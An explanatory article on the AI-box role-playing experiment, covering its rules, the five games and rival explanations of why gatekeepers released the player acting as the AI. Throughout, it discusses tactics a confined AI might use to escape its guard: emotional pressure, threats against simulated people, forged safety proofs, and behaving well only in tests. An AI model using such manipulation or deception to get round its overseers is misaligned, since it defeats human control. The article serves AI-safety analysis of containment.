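# Why gatekeepers released a role-played AI: rival explanations of the AI-box results

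## The AI-box game: rules, players and results

The AI-box experiment is a role-playing game about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). One participant, the AI player, plays an AI that its makers have confined to a computer. The other, the gatekeeper, plays the person who decides whether to let it out. They type messages to each other for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI by knowingly and voluntarily stating that it is out.

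Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), devised the game in 2002 and played the AI five times. Three of the five gatekeepers released him. This is surprising because a gatekeeper can win by typing "no" until the time runs out, and every gatekeeper knew that a person was playing the AI. Neither Yudkowsky nor his opponents published the conversations, so outsiders have had to guess what was said.

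Why the gatekeepers gave in matters for boxing, the proposal to keep a powerful AI safe by confining it and limiting its contact with the world. If talk alone can make a determined guard release an AI, boxing has a weakness that better hardware will not fix. If the gatekeepers gave in for reasons peculiar to the game, their decisions are a poor guide to how a guard would fare against a real AI.

### The claim under test

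The LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* defines a boxed AI as one that can interact with the outside world only through limited communication with a human liaison. The channel has to exist because an AI that nobody can consult is useless, but it exposes at least one person to whatever the AI writes.

Yudkowsky (2002) announced the game in *AI-Box Experiments*, posted on 6 July 2002 to SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI. The post condenses the argument over boxing into a short dialogue. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single line to the programmers, who would keep the AI inside until they were convinced it was safe. The other answers that this might work for an AI duller than a human, but that a transhuman AI, one that thinks faster and better than any person, would make the programmers want to let it out. The first speaker replies that whatever the AI writes, "I can always just say no."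 The second then offers to play the AI for two hours and to pay the gatekeeper $10 if he fails.

Michael Wiik, a list member, called the protocol ridiculous and asked what such experiments would prove. Yudkowsky replied on 7 July 2002 that the test was aimed at people who could not imagine anything even a transhuman AI might say that would convince them against their will. He wanted to show that they were wrong about how they would respond.

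Yudkowsky's reasoning works as an existence proof. If a gatekeeper says that no words could persuade him to release the AI, and a human then talks him into it, his failure to imagine a winning argument was evidently poor evidence that none existed. A transhuman AI could try anything a human could, and more, so it should do at least as well. Later the same day, Yudkowsky wrote that more elaborate schemes, such as putting the box inside a sealed laboratory, are all moot if one can clearly demonstrate that the humans cannot keep the AI in.

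A single release is enough to refute a claim that guards are invulnerable, but it doesn't show how often they would fail. Applying the result to a real AI also requires assuming that the AI could use whatever led the gatekeeper to release the human player. Most of the disagreement about the releases is about that assumption. On the page where he set out the rules, Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

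### The rules

Yudkowsky's first two games, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, produced the most famous results, but they predate the published rules. The parties had agreed in advance only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the McFadzean game, as a guide for future tests. He added that he had voluntarily followed the AI player's part of it in both games, and that he wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's part.

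The protocol bars the AI player from offering real-world considerations. He can promise the gatekeeper anything inside the fiction, but he cannot offer to pay $100 after the game, arrange for somebody else to pay, or hire thugs to threaten his opponent. The only real money involved is the "handicap", a sum that the AI player owes the gatekeeper if the gatekeeper does not release the AI. Yudkowsky's examples all concern things that the AI player would himself bring about. He did not address whether the AI player may point out a real consequence that the result of the game would have anyway, and some people have since read the rule as allowing this, others as forbidding it.

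Within those limits, the AI player may use any means of persuasion, including ones usually considered unethical. He may lie, and the gatekeeper cannot know when he does. If he telephones the gatekeeper outside the game to vouch for the AI's honesty, that call may also be a tactic.

The gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. Neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept something a real AI could plainly use to escape, such as the blueprint for a nanoscale factory or a supposedly read-only internet connection. In this respect, Yudkowsky's task as the AI player was harder than a real AI's would be, because a real AI could escape through a guard's carelessness without the guard deciding to release it.

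In other respects the AI player has an easier task. He supplies the results of every test the gatekeeper runs within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say he has provided one, and both must treat it as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The gatekeeper may not consult friends or require the AI to address a committee, and his character has both the recognised authority and the physical means to release the AI. A laboratory that took boxing seriously could divide that authority among several people. Yudkowsky listed committees as a possible variant and left them for others to try.

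The gatekeeper's main duty is to pay attention. He has to talk to the AI player for the agreed minimum time and cannot turn away and listen to music. Until that time is up, he also cannot arrange to destroy the AI the moment it argues for its freedom.

The gatekeeper, on the other hand, has an unlimited right to refuse. He may resist by logic, by illogic or by "simple refusal to be convinced", and he may drop out of character and answer as himself. Even after hearing a flawless case for release, he may reply that he is talking to a human being over the internet and intends to keep his $10. Any explanation of the releases has to account for why three people did not do this. Russell's and McFadzean's decisions are slightly less puzzling because they played before anyone had written this right down, although Yudkowsky's original offer did invite the gatekeeper to resolve on whatever he liked,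 as firmly as he liked.

The gatekeeper also has the final say in any dispute about the rules, though the AI player may try to talk him into a particular reading. Yudkowsky relied on this point when Wiik suggested that the AI player might lie about following the protocol. He argued that the AI player doesn't win until the gatekeeper publicly states that he let the AI out, so the AI player cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. "If you can get consent, that shows something in itself," he wrote. This is a good answer to the suspicion of cheating the gatekeeper, but a weaker one to the suspicion that both players might have agreed to something outsiders would call a breach, because outsiders would never hear of it.

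They would never hear of it because of the secrecy rule, which forbids either party to reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky's main reason, given in the protocol and repeated on 9 July 2002 when a list member asked to see the conversations, was that he did not want people to read a transcript and conclude that it would not have convinced them. He thought that advocates of boxing would find it harder to persuade themselves that it could not happen to them if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper. He added, apparently as a joke, that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives full control of a computer). Another reason in the protocol is that, with secrecy assured, the AI player need not fear embarrassment over his trickery, nor the gatekeeper over his obstinacy.

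The secrecy rule is well designed for unsettling confident people, but it also withholds the one piece of evidence that would settle why the gatekeepers gave in. Readers who suspect that the winning move would not have worked on most people cannot check.

### The five games

| Gatekeeper | Date | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell | March 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $10 if there is no release | Release |
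| David McFadzean | July 2002 | Yudkowsky pays $20 if there is no release | Release, after about four hours |
| Carl Shulman | Not given | Gatekeeper pays on release; exact sum not given | Release |
| Russell Wallace | Not given | Gatekeeper pays on release; exact sum not given | No release |
| D. Alex | Not given | Gatekeeper pays on release; exact sum not given | No release |

Russell's game began with an ordinary argument about boxing. Yudkowsky had heard the proposal to box an AI many times, and this time he responded by offering to play. The second gatekeeper, McFadzean, was better known in the community and knew that Russell had let the AI out. According to Yudkowsky's (2008) account in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, McFadzean said that the earlier release was not proof and that he was still convinced nothing could make him do the same. Yudkowsky asked whether he believed that even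 a transhuman AI could not persuade him. McFadzean thought about it seriously and said he could not imagine anything such an AI might say that would persuade him, and they agreed to play.

Yudkowsky told Hal Finney, a member of the list, that the McFadzean game ran into overtime and lasted about four hours in all. A gatekeeper has to listen for only two hours, after which the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper allows. McFadzean could therefore have stopped halfway through and collected his $20, but he stayed and changed his mind after he was free to leave.

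Finney was impressed by the results but wondered how committed the two gatekeepers had been. He suggested that each future gatekeeper first have a public conversation in which third parties could ask why he wanted to keep the AI in and give him more reasons to do so. Yudkowsky promised to propose this next time and added the suggestion to the protocol page. He did not indicate in his later account whether such a conversation took place.

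Yudkowsky played the other three games after people began to offer him thousands of dollars, in one example $5,000, if he could talk them into releasing the AI. His stated policy in 2002 had been to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine losing to a transhuman AI. He wrote that the new challengers did not seem sincerely convinced that they could resist one and were mostly curious, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it and played three of them. He won the first game, lost the next two and then stopped, because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

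These later games are thinly documented. Yudkowsky's 2008 account gives no dates, names or sums for the individual games, and the names come from later forum discussions. A secondary web page, *AI-Box Experiment*, places the offers in 2004 to 2005, which is plausible but not first-hand. The $5,000 figure is best read as the top of the range that people offered, not as a record of what Shulman, Wallace or D. Alex staked. Wallace commented publicly under the 2008 post, but only about his own game. He confirmed that he had not let the AI out and said that he and Yudkowsky had followed the spirit as well as the letter of the protocol.

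The direction of payment changed between the two groups of games, which summaries of the experiment often obscure. In the earlier games, Yudkowsky would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had held out, so releasing the AI meant only forgoing a small gain. In the later games, the gatekeeper would pay Yudkowsky thousands of dollars of his own money if he released the AI. This differed from the handicap in the protocol, under which only the AI player ever pays. It is unclear from Yudkowsky's account whether he also owed Wallace and D. Alex anything when they held out. Both of his losses and one of his three wins came in the later games, when a release was expensive for the gatekeeper.

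### Five explanations

Yudkowsky has disclosed little about his method, saying only that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way". There are five rival explanations of the releases, and more than one may be true, even of the same game.

- Yudkowsky won by argument and emotional pressure inside the game, much as a real AI might try to do.
- The gatekeepers came from a small circle of people who already took dangerous AI seriously, and this made them easier to persuade than most guards would be.
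- With only a few dollars to lose and no actual danger behind the door, they had little reason to hold out.
- Yudkowsky, or the gatekeepers' own reflection, convinced them that a reported release would do good in the real world by making people take the risks of AI seriously.
- The releases were not honest results at all, and a secret payment, a threat or an agreement to stage the outcome lay behind them.

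## Persuasion by argument and pressure inside the game

Yudkowsky says he talked three people into releasing him and kept to the rules. His one hint about the method, given on Hacker News, was that he had done it the hard way. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he added that he had not bribed the other player or otherwise violated the spirit of the experiment.

If true, the denial rules out payment. "The spirit of the experiment" is vaguer, because Yudkowsky invented the experiment and nobody else knows what he thought its spirit allowed. Wallace's assurance that he saw no cheap tricks is vague in the same way, and it concerns a game that Yudkowsky lost. One commenter asked what trick would not count as cheap when the aim is to make somebody knowingly give up money and admit that he was fooled.

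Yudkowsky's comments under the post are the best first-hand evidence that he put the gatekeepers under pressure as well as arguing with them. He wrote that he had wanted to run the games partly because he thought he had an ability he could never test in real life. He wondered whether his ethics were really holding him back or whether he was overestimating himself. He stopped partly because going all-out against someone meant practising abilities he did not think he should practise. He also came to suspect that his opponents had not understood what they were agreeing to, so that "there wasn't really informed consent". He would have had little cause to worry about consent if he had only given them good reasons for releasing an AI.

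### Why failing to imagine an argument proves little

Yudkowsky wrote that the game had never seemed impossible to him. He reasoned that when people cannot think of any argument that would convince them of something, their brains have searched for one without success so far, which does not prove that none exists.

Failing to think of a persuasive argument is weaker evidence that none exists when the person searching is less capable or searches only briefly. A gatekeeper who spends a few minutes imagining what a smarter mind might say covers very little of what it could say. One commenter argued that anyone who believes no AI could persuade him needs an enormous amount of evidence, because there are so many possible AIs. Another pointed out that the gatekeeper has to resist every attempt, because the AI needs to succeed only once.

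This reasoning concerns what a gatekeeper can be brought to believe, but the outcome of the game depends on what he does. The rules let him refuse without a reason, so he may have no answer to an argument and still type "no". Yudkowsky's point works against someone who says "I can't imagine an argument that would convince me", but much less well against someone who says "I would refuse however good the argument was". To win against the second person, the AI player has to weaken his resolve, which is why most versions of this explanation include some emotional pressure.

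Some researchers have accepted the persuasion account without question. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper on confining artificial general intelligence, cites the releases to support the claim that a clever enough AI might convince or trick its operator. It concludes that an untrusted AI past some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations at all, and that at a higher level developers should handle even its log files with great care. The passage notes that the gatekeepers had money to lose but omits the two who refused to release the AI.

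Yudkowsky's argument also requires that an AI could persuade at least as well as he did. That now looks right for ordinary persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which people conversed by text with either a human persuader or an AI, without being told which. The AI was more persuasive than the human experts. But changing someone's view in conversation is easier than getting a forewarned opponent to do the one thing he has resolved not to do, so the experiments are better evidence about the AI's skill than about the gatekeeper's resistance.

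### Guesses about what he said in character

Some readers guessed that Yudkowsky had threatened to destroy the world unless the gatekeeper released him at once, or had offered a trillion dollars within the story. Yudkowsky rejected these guesses because the gatekeeper would probably just go on saying "no". He thought people who proposed such tactics were trying to convince themselves that the problem was easy.

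More plausible guesses have the AI appealing to the gatekeeper's conscience. It might say that it is a person, that it has done nothing wrong and that nobody has the right to imprison it, or that people are dying while it sits idle and it could save some of them. Nominull, commenting on the post in 2008, suggested both appeals but thought both were weak. He expected the appeal about the dying to work only on an exceptionally bad gatekeeper. He thought the appeal to the AI's rights would fail because anyone who gave even slight weight to overall consequences would put the fate of the world first.

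The web page *AI-Box Experiment* rates the appeal about the dying slightly higher, as effective against some people. It notes, however, that the gatekeeper can defeat the appeal by dropping out of character, because nobody really dies if Yudkowsky loses the game.

Another guess is that the AI argued from the threat of rival projects. If one team has built a powerful AI, other teams are probably close behind, and some of them will be less careful. The gatekeeper then has to choose between this AI, which may be friendly, and a later one that probably will not be. This is a better argument than the moral appeals because the gatekeeper does not have to trust the AI completely, only to think it more likely to be friendly than the later one. A commenter who signed as Jeff wrote that this argument would convince him. He doubted that Yudkowsky had used it, though, because Yudkowsky seemed to regard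 mainstream AI research as too far off track to matter.

One reasonable reply, suggested by another reader, is that building such an AI might take resources on the scale of a Moon landing, in which case the gatekeeper could fairly easily check whether a rival existed. The protocol does not obviously rule out this reply. It lets the AI player dictate the results of tests on the AI and the story of how it was built, but it does not mention what other laboratories are doing.

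Nominull's own best guess was that the AI simulates a large number of people and threatens to torment them unless the gatekeeper releases it. He said this was the only argument he had found that would work on him. Another commenter replied that an AI willing to take hostages has shown itself hostile, so the gatekeeper has no reason to expect it to keep its word. Robert Miles later objected that although a superhuman AI might be able to carry out such a threat, Yudkowsky could not simulate anybody, and the gatekeeper knew it.

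Miles's objection partly applies to every guess of this kind. Each gives the imagined guard a reason to release the imagined AI, but the real gatekeeper could always answer as himself instead of as the guard.

### Nominull's argument by elimination

Nominull tried to get further by ruling out methods that Yudkowsky could not have used. He made four claims.

1. Yudkowsky has no method that works on every gatekeeper. A rock left on the "don't let Eliezer out" button would beat him.
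2. He has no general power to make people do things. If he had, he would never need to worry about finding donors for the Singularity Institute.
3. He did not use a sound argument. He would then have been persuaded by it himself, and he would not regard gatekeepers' openness to persuasion as a problem.
4. He did not trick the gatekeeper into a mistake. He would have needed an error that other people in the field would miss, even though they expected trickery and could fall back on "no" whenever they felt confused.

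By elimination, Nominull thought the method depended on the gatekeeper being human and on the setting of the game, and did not involve fooling him about whether release was safe. Nominull inferred that Yudkowsky must have put the gatekeeper in a position where he would rather release the AI, knowing this was wrong, than admit to its face that he would keep it locked up.

A rock would never release the AI, but the gatekeepers were not trying to ignore it, and the rules required them to pay attention. Wallace reported that throughout his game he treated the question of release as one "to be seriously asked", although he was never on the verge of releasing the AI. A laboratory would have the same difficulty, because anyone who wants to use the AI has to listen to it, and a guard who listens can in principle change his mind. One commenter remarked that running an AI with a rock permanently on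 the keyboard is equivalent to not running it.

Yudkowsky replied to the claim about donors that he was "once again aghast" at how many readers assumed he had no ethics. His answer is fair, since someone might use a power in a game that his opponent has agreed to play and refuse to use it on donors. The results are better evidence for Nominull's conclusion, because a power that worked on everybody would not have failed against Wallace and D. Alex. Another reader, who had just learned of these two losses, took them as some evidence that Yudkowsky had no reliable clever trick.

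Nominull's weakest claim is about sound arguments. One reply was that Yudkowsky's long-term goal was to build an AI that people could trust enough to release, so he could hardly think that every argument for releasing an AI was bad. Nominull also overlooked that the AI player supplies many of the premises in the game, and an argument can be good if those premises are true. Yudkowsky could therefore find an argument convincing within the story and still worry about guards who accept it, since a real AI could lie about the same premises.

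Several commenters disputed the claim about tricks. They argued that Yudkowsky knew the arguments about AI better than most people and had surely seen many that were nearly correct. He also had far longer to construct a subtle error than the gatekeeper had to find it. Another commenter, Mestroyer, added that two hours of skilled explanation could leave the gatekeeper falsely confident that he understood the matter. That is a good answer to Nominull's point about falling back on "no", because a gatekeeper who knows to refuse when confused will see no need to refuse if he wrongly thinks he understands.

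Nominull has not ruled out either an argument that is sound within the story or a well-made deception, so his conclusion doesn't follow by elimination. It may still be right, since it fits Yudkowsky's unease about consent and explains how a gatekeeper could give in without believing that release was safe.

Another commenter, developing the same idea, wrote that readers look for an argument that would persuade them while they are calm and thinking clearly. After hours of pressure, a gatekeeper might not be thinking clearly, and might need only an argument good enough to let him give in without losing face. On this account, a transcript might disappoint readers because it would not put them in the gatekeeper's state of mind.

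The secrecy rule may have helped too. A comment in *AI box*, an online discussion of what a confined AI might say to avoid destruction, suggests that gatekeepers respond differently when they know the public will scrutinise what they type. Without an audience, a gatekeeper has less reason to look firm and can show doubt.

Discomfort alone does not easily explain the releases, for two reasons. First, the commenter who stressed pressure also wondered whether Yudkowsky had simply made his opponents want the conversation to end, which fits badly with McFadzean's game, since it went on for about two hours after he was free to stop. Second, release was also embarrassing. A gatekeeper who gave in to avoid seeming cold or stubborn in a private chat then had to tell a mailing list that he had failed at something he had called easy. The explanation requires that the private discomfort felt worse at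 the time than the public embarrassment to come. People do make such choices, but nobody has shown that Russell, McFadzean or Shulman did.

Strange7, another commenter, thought that Nominull's account also explained why Yudkowsky began to lose. People proud enough of their determination to risk thousands of dollars on it would eventually be willing to say outright that they were keeping the AI in. This is plausible for Wallace and D. Alex, but Shulman played in the same group of games and released Yudkowsky.

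### Fictional proof that the AI is safe

Another version of the explanation emphasizes Yudkowsky's rules more than his skill. The AI player dictates the result of every test, even an inspection of the AI's source code, so a gatekeeper could receive strong evidence, within the story, that the AI is safe. He might then release it without having been manipulated.

This explanation fits the people Yudkowsky was playing against. Supporters of boxing usually planned, as he described it in 2002, to build an AI and confine it only until it convinced them that it was friendly. The AI player could therefore claim that the AI had met their condition for release, and a gatekeeper who still refused would be abandoning his own plan.

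In a short example by Doug S., a commenter on the 2008 post, the gatekeeper asks who built the AI, and the AI sends him technical papers. After he spends a day reading them, the AI player tells him that he has found a design that appears to do what its makers intended, with mathematical proofs that the AI will keep its goals however much it modifies itself. He does not completely understand the proofs. He asks for the source code, and the AI player tells him that it looks clean. Doug S. thought that he could be persuaded to release an AI this way, because the AI player can provide evidence, while a stranger in a chat channel could only make assertions.

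The strength of that evidence depends on whether the AI could have forged it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gatekeeper initially gives the AI a 10% chance of being safe, and that a safe AI always passes the inspection. If an unsafe AI would pass only 1% of the time, a clean result raises the probability of safety to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01), or about 92%. If an unsafe AI can always make its code look safe, it also passes every time, and the probability stays at 10%.

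Yudkowsky's protocol supports the second calculation, because it assumes the AI is advanced enough to rewrite its own source code and manipulate the appearance of its own thoughts. The AI player therefore decides what the gatekeeper sees, but the gatekeeper does not have to believe it. One reader of Doug S.'s example would have kept the AI in for this reason. Another gave the simpler reason that the AI's creators understood the design better than he did and had still started it in a box. Even the favourable calculation leaves about one chance in twelve that the AI is unsafe, which is a lot if a mistake could end humanity.

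A commenter named Smallwood proposed a more elaborate test, in which the gatekeeper would run a copy of the AI's code in a simulated world, release it there and watch what it did. Someone asked how the gatekeeper would know that the AI had handed over its real code. The reply was that he wouldn't need to know, because he could release the same code he had tested. Another reader objected that an AI that could tell a simulation from reality might behave well in the simulation and badly in reality. Even if the AI player reports that the test went well, a careful gatekeeper can always find a reason to doubt what the result means.

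Timwi, a user of the forum LessWrong, thought the rule made the game pointless. In *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), he saw nothing that limited the rule to the protocol's example of a cure for cancer. The AI could also say it had provided a text crafted to fire the right neurons in the gatekeeper's brain and convince him that he had to release it. The players would have to assume that this text existed too, and the AI would win within seconds, so Timwi wondered why Yudkowsky had needed two hours.

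Oscar_Cunningham replied that a more precise rule would let the AI provide only what both players agree it could provide. The gatekeeper doesn't believe that an AI can take over someone's mind, so the AI player cannot just declare that it has done so and must actually persuade him. This repair is sensible because the dispute is about whether words can overpower a guard, and a rule that assumed the answer would make the game useless. Armok_GoB offered the more playful defence that the text would be in a file whose name warned that it would hack the reader's mind, and that nobody would be stupid enough to open it, though another user replied that he would read it.

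The published rules block Timwi's shortcut even without the repair, because the gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily. Yudkowsky also wrote that the gatekeeper doesn't have to care about the test results or the AI's history. Even if the AI player declares that a mind-controlling text exists, he can't declare that it has changed the mind of the person playing the gatekeeper.

Under Oscar_Cunningham's repair, a gatekeeper who believes that researchers could one day prove an AI safe has to let the AI player produce such a proof within the story, but one who thinks no such proof is possible can reject it, as he would reject the mind-controlling text. The explanation is therefore strongest for gatekeepers who had said in advance that they would release an AI once it had shown itself safe.

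This explanation also requires the gatekeepers to have played along with the story. In July 2002 Anders Sandberg, who took part in an online discussion of the first two games, suggested running the game as a role-playing scenario. He joked that his own gaming group might find it too easy to let the AI out, since they had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky asked him to label any such results as role-playing. He explained that role-players want both sides to have a fair chance, whereas in the experiment it would have been a legitimate result for the AI to have no chance at all. A gatekeeper who thought like a role-player might feel that an AI had earned its release by passing every test.

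The order of events counts against this explanation. Yudkowsky won his games against Russell and McFadzean before he wrote the protocol, so neither man had agreed to the rule on test results. He may have dictated results anyway, and that experience may have prompted the rule, but they were not bound to accept what he said. Wallace, by his own account, did play under the protocol, and he kept the AI in. Fictional proof may have helped Yudkowsky in some games, but he evidently did not need the rule to win, and having it did not guarantee a win.

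## Gatekeepers drawn from people already concerned about AI

What Yudkowsky said in the games may have worked because of who his gatekeepers were. As far as anyone can trace them, they came from a few mailing lists and forums whose members had spent years discussing machines smarter than humans, and many of those members knew him. If such people are easier to persuade to release an AI than most guards would be, the results suffer from a selection effect, because the people tested differ from the people the conclusion is about.

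Anyone who agreed to play had to think a conversation with a boxed AI was worth at least two hours of their time, and had to accept Yudkowsky as a fair stand-in for a superhuman mind. Most people would have done neither. This explanation can hold even if the gatekeepers were not gullible or dishonest. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky quoted a Something Awful forum member who had heard about the releases and wrote that he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. The protocol forbids reading other pages, but someone with that attitude might have made a good gatekeeper, and there is no record of anyone like him playing against Yudkowsky.

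### The gatekeepers' ties to Yudkowsky's circle

Of the two relevant mailing lists, SL4 was closer to Yudkowsky, and its archive was on the same website as his protocol. In April 2001, a correspondent recommending SL4 listed its recent topics as building an open-source "seed AI" (an AI meant to improve its own design), the public reaction to the Singularity (the expected upheaval when machines overtake human intelligence), and how the Singularity Institute should handle the media. Members who discussed the institute's media relations were probably sympathetic to it.

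The Extropians list, which the Extropy Institute launched in the 1990s, was older and broader. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Yudkowsky, Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky among its notable members. The list's archive contains Yudkowsky's announcement of 6 July 2002, which links to SL4 messages about both games he had played by then.

McFadzean's ties are the best documented. In August 1996 he was already posting to the Extropians mailing list, where he recommended readings on evolution, AI and artificial life. He signed as "Memetic Engineer" of the Church of Virus, a reference to memetics, the study of how ideas spread. In *Javien*, McFadzean (2000) counted himself among the "long time Extropians" who had founded a company to build a replacement for the list. He had therefore been part of this circle for about six years when he played,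 which fits Yudkowsky's description of him as a better-known figure in the community. But these messages are about books and software, and they do not show that he was a friend of Yudkowsky's or agreed with him about the dangers of AI.

Much less is known about Russell. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his game to 8 March 2002, and the four SL4 messages about it suggest that the argument that led to it took place on that list. There is no record of how well he knew Yudkowsky.

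Of all the gatekeepers, Shulman later had the closest tie to Yudkowsky. According to *Carl Shulman*, a reference page on LessWrong, he worked at a hedge fund and a law firm before becoming a research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, where he wrote several papers on AI risk. Some readers trust the result less because of this tie. In *Discussion*, a LessWrong thread about Yudkowsky's accomplishments, one commenter was "a little suspicious" that Shulman had released the AI when two others had not. Another, who had no connection with the institute, thought that persuading somebody like himself would count for more than persuading Shulman. Both remarks are reasonable if Shulman already worked with Yudkowsky when he played, but the page does not establish that. Given his later career, he probably took AI risk seriously early on, though the game may also have helped to interest him in it.

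Of the two who refused, Wallace can be placed in the same milieu with some confidence, though only from what he wrote afterwards. In the comments on the 2008 post, he discussed whether an AI could beat him if it had an "upload copy" of his mind and "Jupiter brain hardware" (a computer the size of a planet) on which to run experiments. Both terms belong to the vocabulary of the Extropians and SL4. Only a name and a result are available for D. Alex.

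Membership in the circle therefore cannot explain why Shulman released the AI and Wallace did not. It could still explain why anyone released it, if everyone in the circle was somewhat easier to persuade than an outsider. Testing that would require a group of outsiders who had played Yudkowsky under the same rules, and no such group exists.

### Sympathy with the cause

People who raise the selection objection often treat four claims as one, though the evidence for each is different: that the gatekeepers sympathised with the cause, that they held premises which made certain arguments persuasive, that they deferred to Yudkowsky, and that they never cared much whether the AI stayed in the box.

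In *AI in a box*, a discussion on a utilitarian forum, Arepo (2011) noted that Yudkowsky was keen to find people who said they would definitely keep the AI in. Arepo thought this selected, intentionally or not, for people who were at least sympathetic to the view that humanity should not create AI. DanielLC replied that the gatekeepers rejected the conclusion Yudkowsky was trying to prove, and that he would not need an experiment if he could simply convince them that boxing fails. Arepo answered that the experiment was aimed at everyone who would later hear of it, not only at the person playing.

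Arepo and DanielLC were arguing about two separate beliefs, that a powerful AI would be dangerous and that a box would not hold it. An advocate of boxing normally accepts the danger, since otherwise he would have no use for a box, but denies that the AI could get out. Yudkowsky's policy of playing only against advocates of boxing who could not imagine losing therefore favoured people who shared his view of the danger but trusted the box. Arepo is right that they were not a neutral sample, and DanielLC is right that a release would embarrass them by discrediting their own proposal.

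The policy also suited Yudkowsky's original purpose better than critics sometimes allow. If the aim was to show that confident advocates of boxing were wrong about how they would act as gatekeepers, they were the right people to test. The selection effect becomes a problem when someone uses the releases to predict what gatekeepers in general would do.

A gatekeeper might instead sympathise with the AI itself. One later commenter on the 2008 post was "reasonably certain" they would fail as a guard, because they cared about an imprisoned AI and hoped for what a friendly one could do, and so would refuse the role. Yudkowsky's conditions rule out anyone who expects to give in, so they would have excluded the most sympathetic candidates. Nominull suggested that the gatekeepers might be open to the idea that AI deserves to supplant humanity, because he thought they were AI researchers. Nothing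 in the surviving messages shows that Russell or McFadzean was an AI researcher.

### Shared premises

A gatekeeper can want to keep the AI in and still hold beliefs that make release easy to argue for. If he already thinks that an AI could redesign itself, that the first powerful AI will decide what happens to everybody, and that a safe one would save many lives, the AI player only has to convince him that this AI is the safe one. A gatekeeper new to these ideas would have to learn them during the conversation from the AI player, who has the most to gain by teaching them.

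One commenter under the 2008 post described how such an argument might begin. The AI player would get the gatekeeper to agree that people build an AI to learn from it and eventually hope to build one trustworthy enough to release. A gatekeeper who agrees has conceded that release is sometimes right, and the AI player can spend the remaining time on whether this is one of those times. The commenter thought this "doable 3 times out of 5", which exactly matches Yudkowsky's record, so the figure was fitted to known results rather than predicted.

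A later remark by Yudkowsky supports this version. Someone asked what it would take for him to win against a very clever and very wealthy outsider such as Sergey Brin or Mark Zuckerberg, and another reader guessed that he would lose most of his advantages against people like that. Yudkowsky agreed, writing that they would lack the background knowledge to role-play the conversation and would presumably be less willing to lose money on a bet they had not proposed themselves. He would have been surprised if unsolicited approaches to them had worked.

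This concession matters because it means his record depended partly on whom he played. It is less clear that background knowledge made his opponents easier to persuade. Someone who has never thought about what a boxed AI might offer or conceal can hardly play its guard, and the game might fail before any persuasion began. The staff of an AI laboratory would have the knowledge that Brin and Zuckerberg supposedly lacked.

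One commenter in *Discussion* suggested that Yudkowsky won by appealing to acausal trade, a supposed form of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, in which each does its part because it predicts that the other will do the same. The commenter suspected that this had convinced Shulman and others, and that the gatekeepers who refused had either not understood the theory or not trusted it. Few people outside the circle would have understood such an argument, so if it did work, the results clearly depended on who the gatekeepers were. However, another reader observed of a similar proposal that all five games took place before the decision theories behind such reasoning were publicly known in much detail, which makes the explanation less likely. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because it attributes every refusal to a failure to understand or trust the theory.

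Shared premises can also help the guard. Somebody who has spent years reading about AIs that fake friendliness knows why a friendly conversation proves little, and a newcomer may not. Wallace had evidently thought about which advantages would let an AI beat him and which would not. He believed that nothing that knew about him only by ordinary means could make him do arbitrary things over a chat channel. That is close to the conviction Yudkowsky's policy required, although Yudkowsky described the later challengers as merely curious. Wallace wrote this after he had won, so winning may have made him surer.

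To counter this kind of selection, Arepo proposed a panel of gatekeepers with fiercely opposed beliefs who would have to agree unanimously before the AI went free. It would include a firm religious believer, a confirmed atheist, an AI pessimist like Yudkowsky, an AI optimist like Kurzweil, and a person picked as randomly as possible from the general population. No appeal to a single conviction would work on all of them. But requiring unanimity makes the game much harder for reasons unrelated to selection, so having the randomly chosen person play alone would be a more useful test.

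### Deference to Yudkowsky

The gatekeepers may have been swayed more by who Yudkowsky was than by his arguments. He worked on AI safety full time, and in the game he played an AI smarter than the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper who could not answer one of his points might have assumed that he himself was at fault, whereas he would have dismissed the same point from a stranger.

People who admired Yudkowsky did not always agree with him. Ron Garret, who commented at length under the 2008 post, had "enormous respect" for him and thought him one of the great unsung intellects of the time. Yet Garret was also the most persistent sceptic in that discussion, and suggested that the releases were a hoax.

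The gatekeepers' willingness to play also counts against deference. A commenter planning his own strategy noted that anyone willing to be a gatekeeper must trust his own judgement above that of others in the same position. This was true of McFadzean, who knew that Russell had released the AI and told Yudkowsky that this proved nothing. Gatekeepers may still have become more deferential over four hours of conversation. Without the transcript, it would be hard to distinguish deference from persuasion, because a gatekeeper who accepts an argument on an expert's authority will usually report that the argument convinced him. A game against an anonymous AI player would test the arguments without the influence of the player's reputation.

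### Finney's question about commitment

Finney raised the last of the four possibilities on 8 July 2002, two days after the announcement. The gatekeepers had said they were firmly committed, but Finney wondered what harm they thought giving in would do, and what reason they had to keep the AI confined at all.

Yudkowsky's policy does not answer this. It required a gatekeeper to advocate boxing and to be unable to imagine losing, which are both conditions on the gatekeeper's beliefs. A gatekeeper can be certain he will win without caring much whether he does. He may also favour boxing only as a precaution until the AI seems safe, in which case he has no strong reason to resist once it does.

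Finney's remedy was to interview each gatekeeper publicly before the game, ideally with a published transcript. A release would be far more impressive if readers had first seen how convinced the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point". Later that day, Sandberg proposed a role-playing scenario with partly the same aim, since a suitable story could give the guard a stronger motive to keep the AI in.

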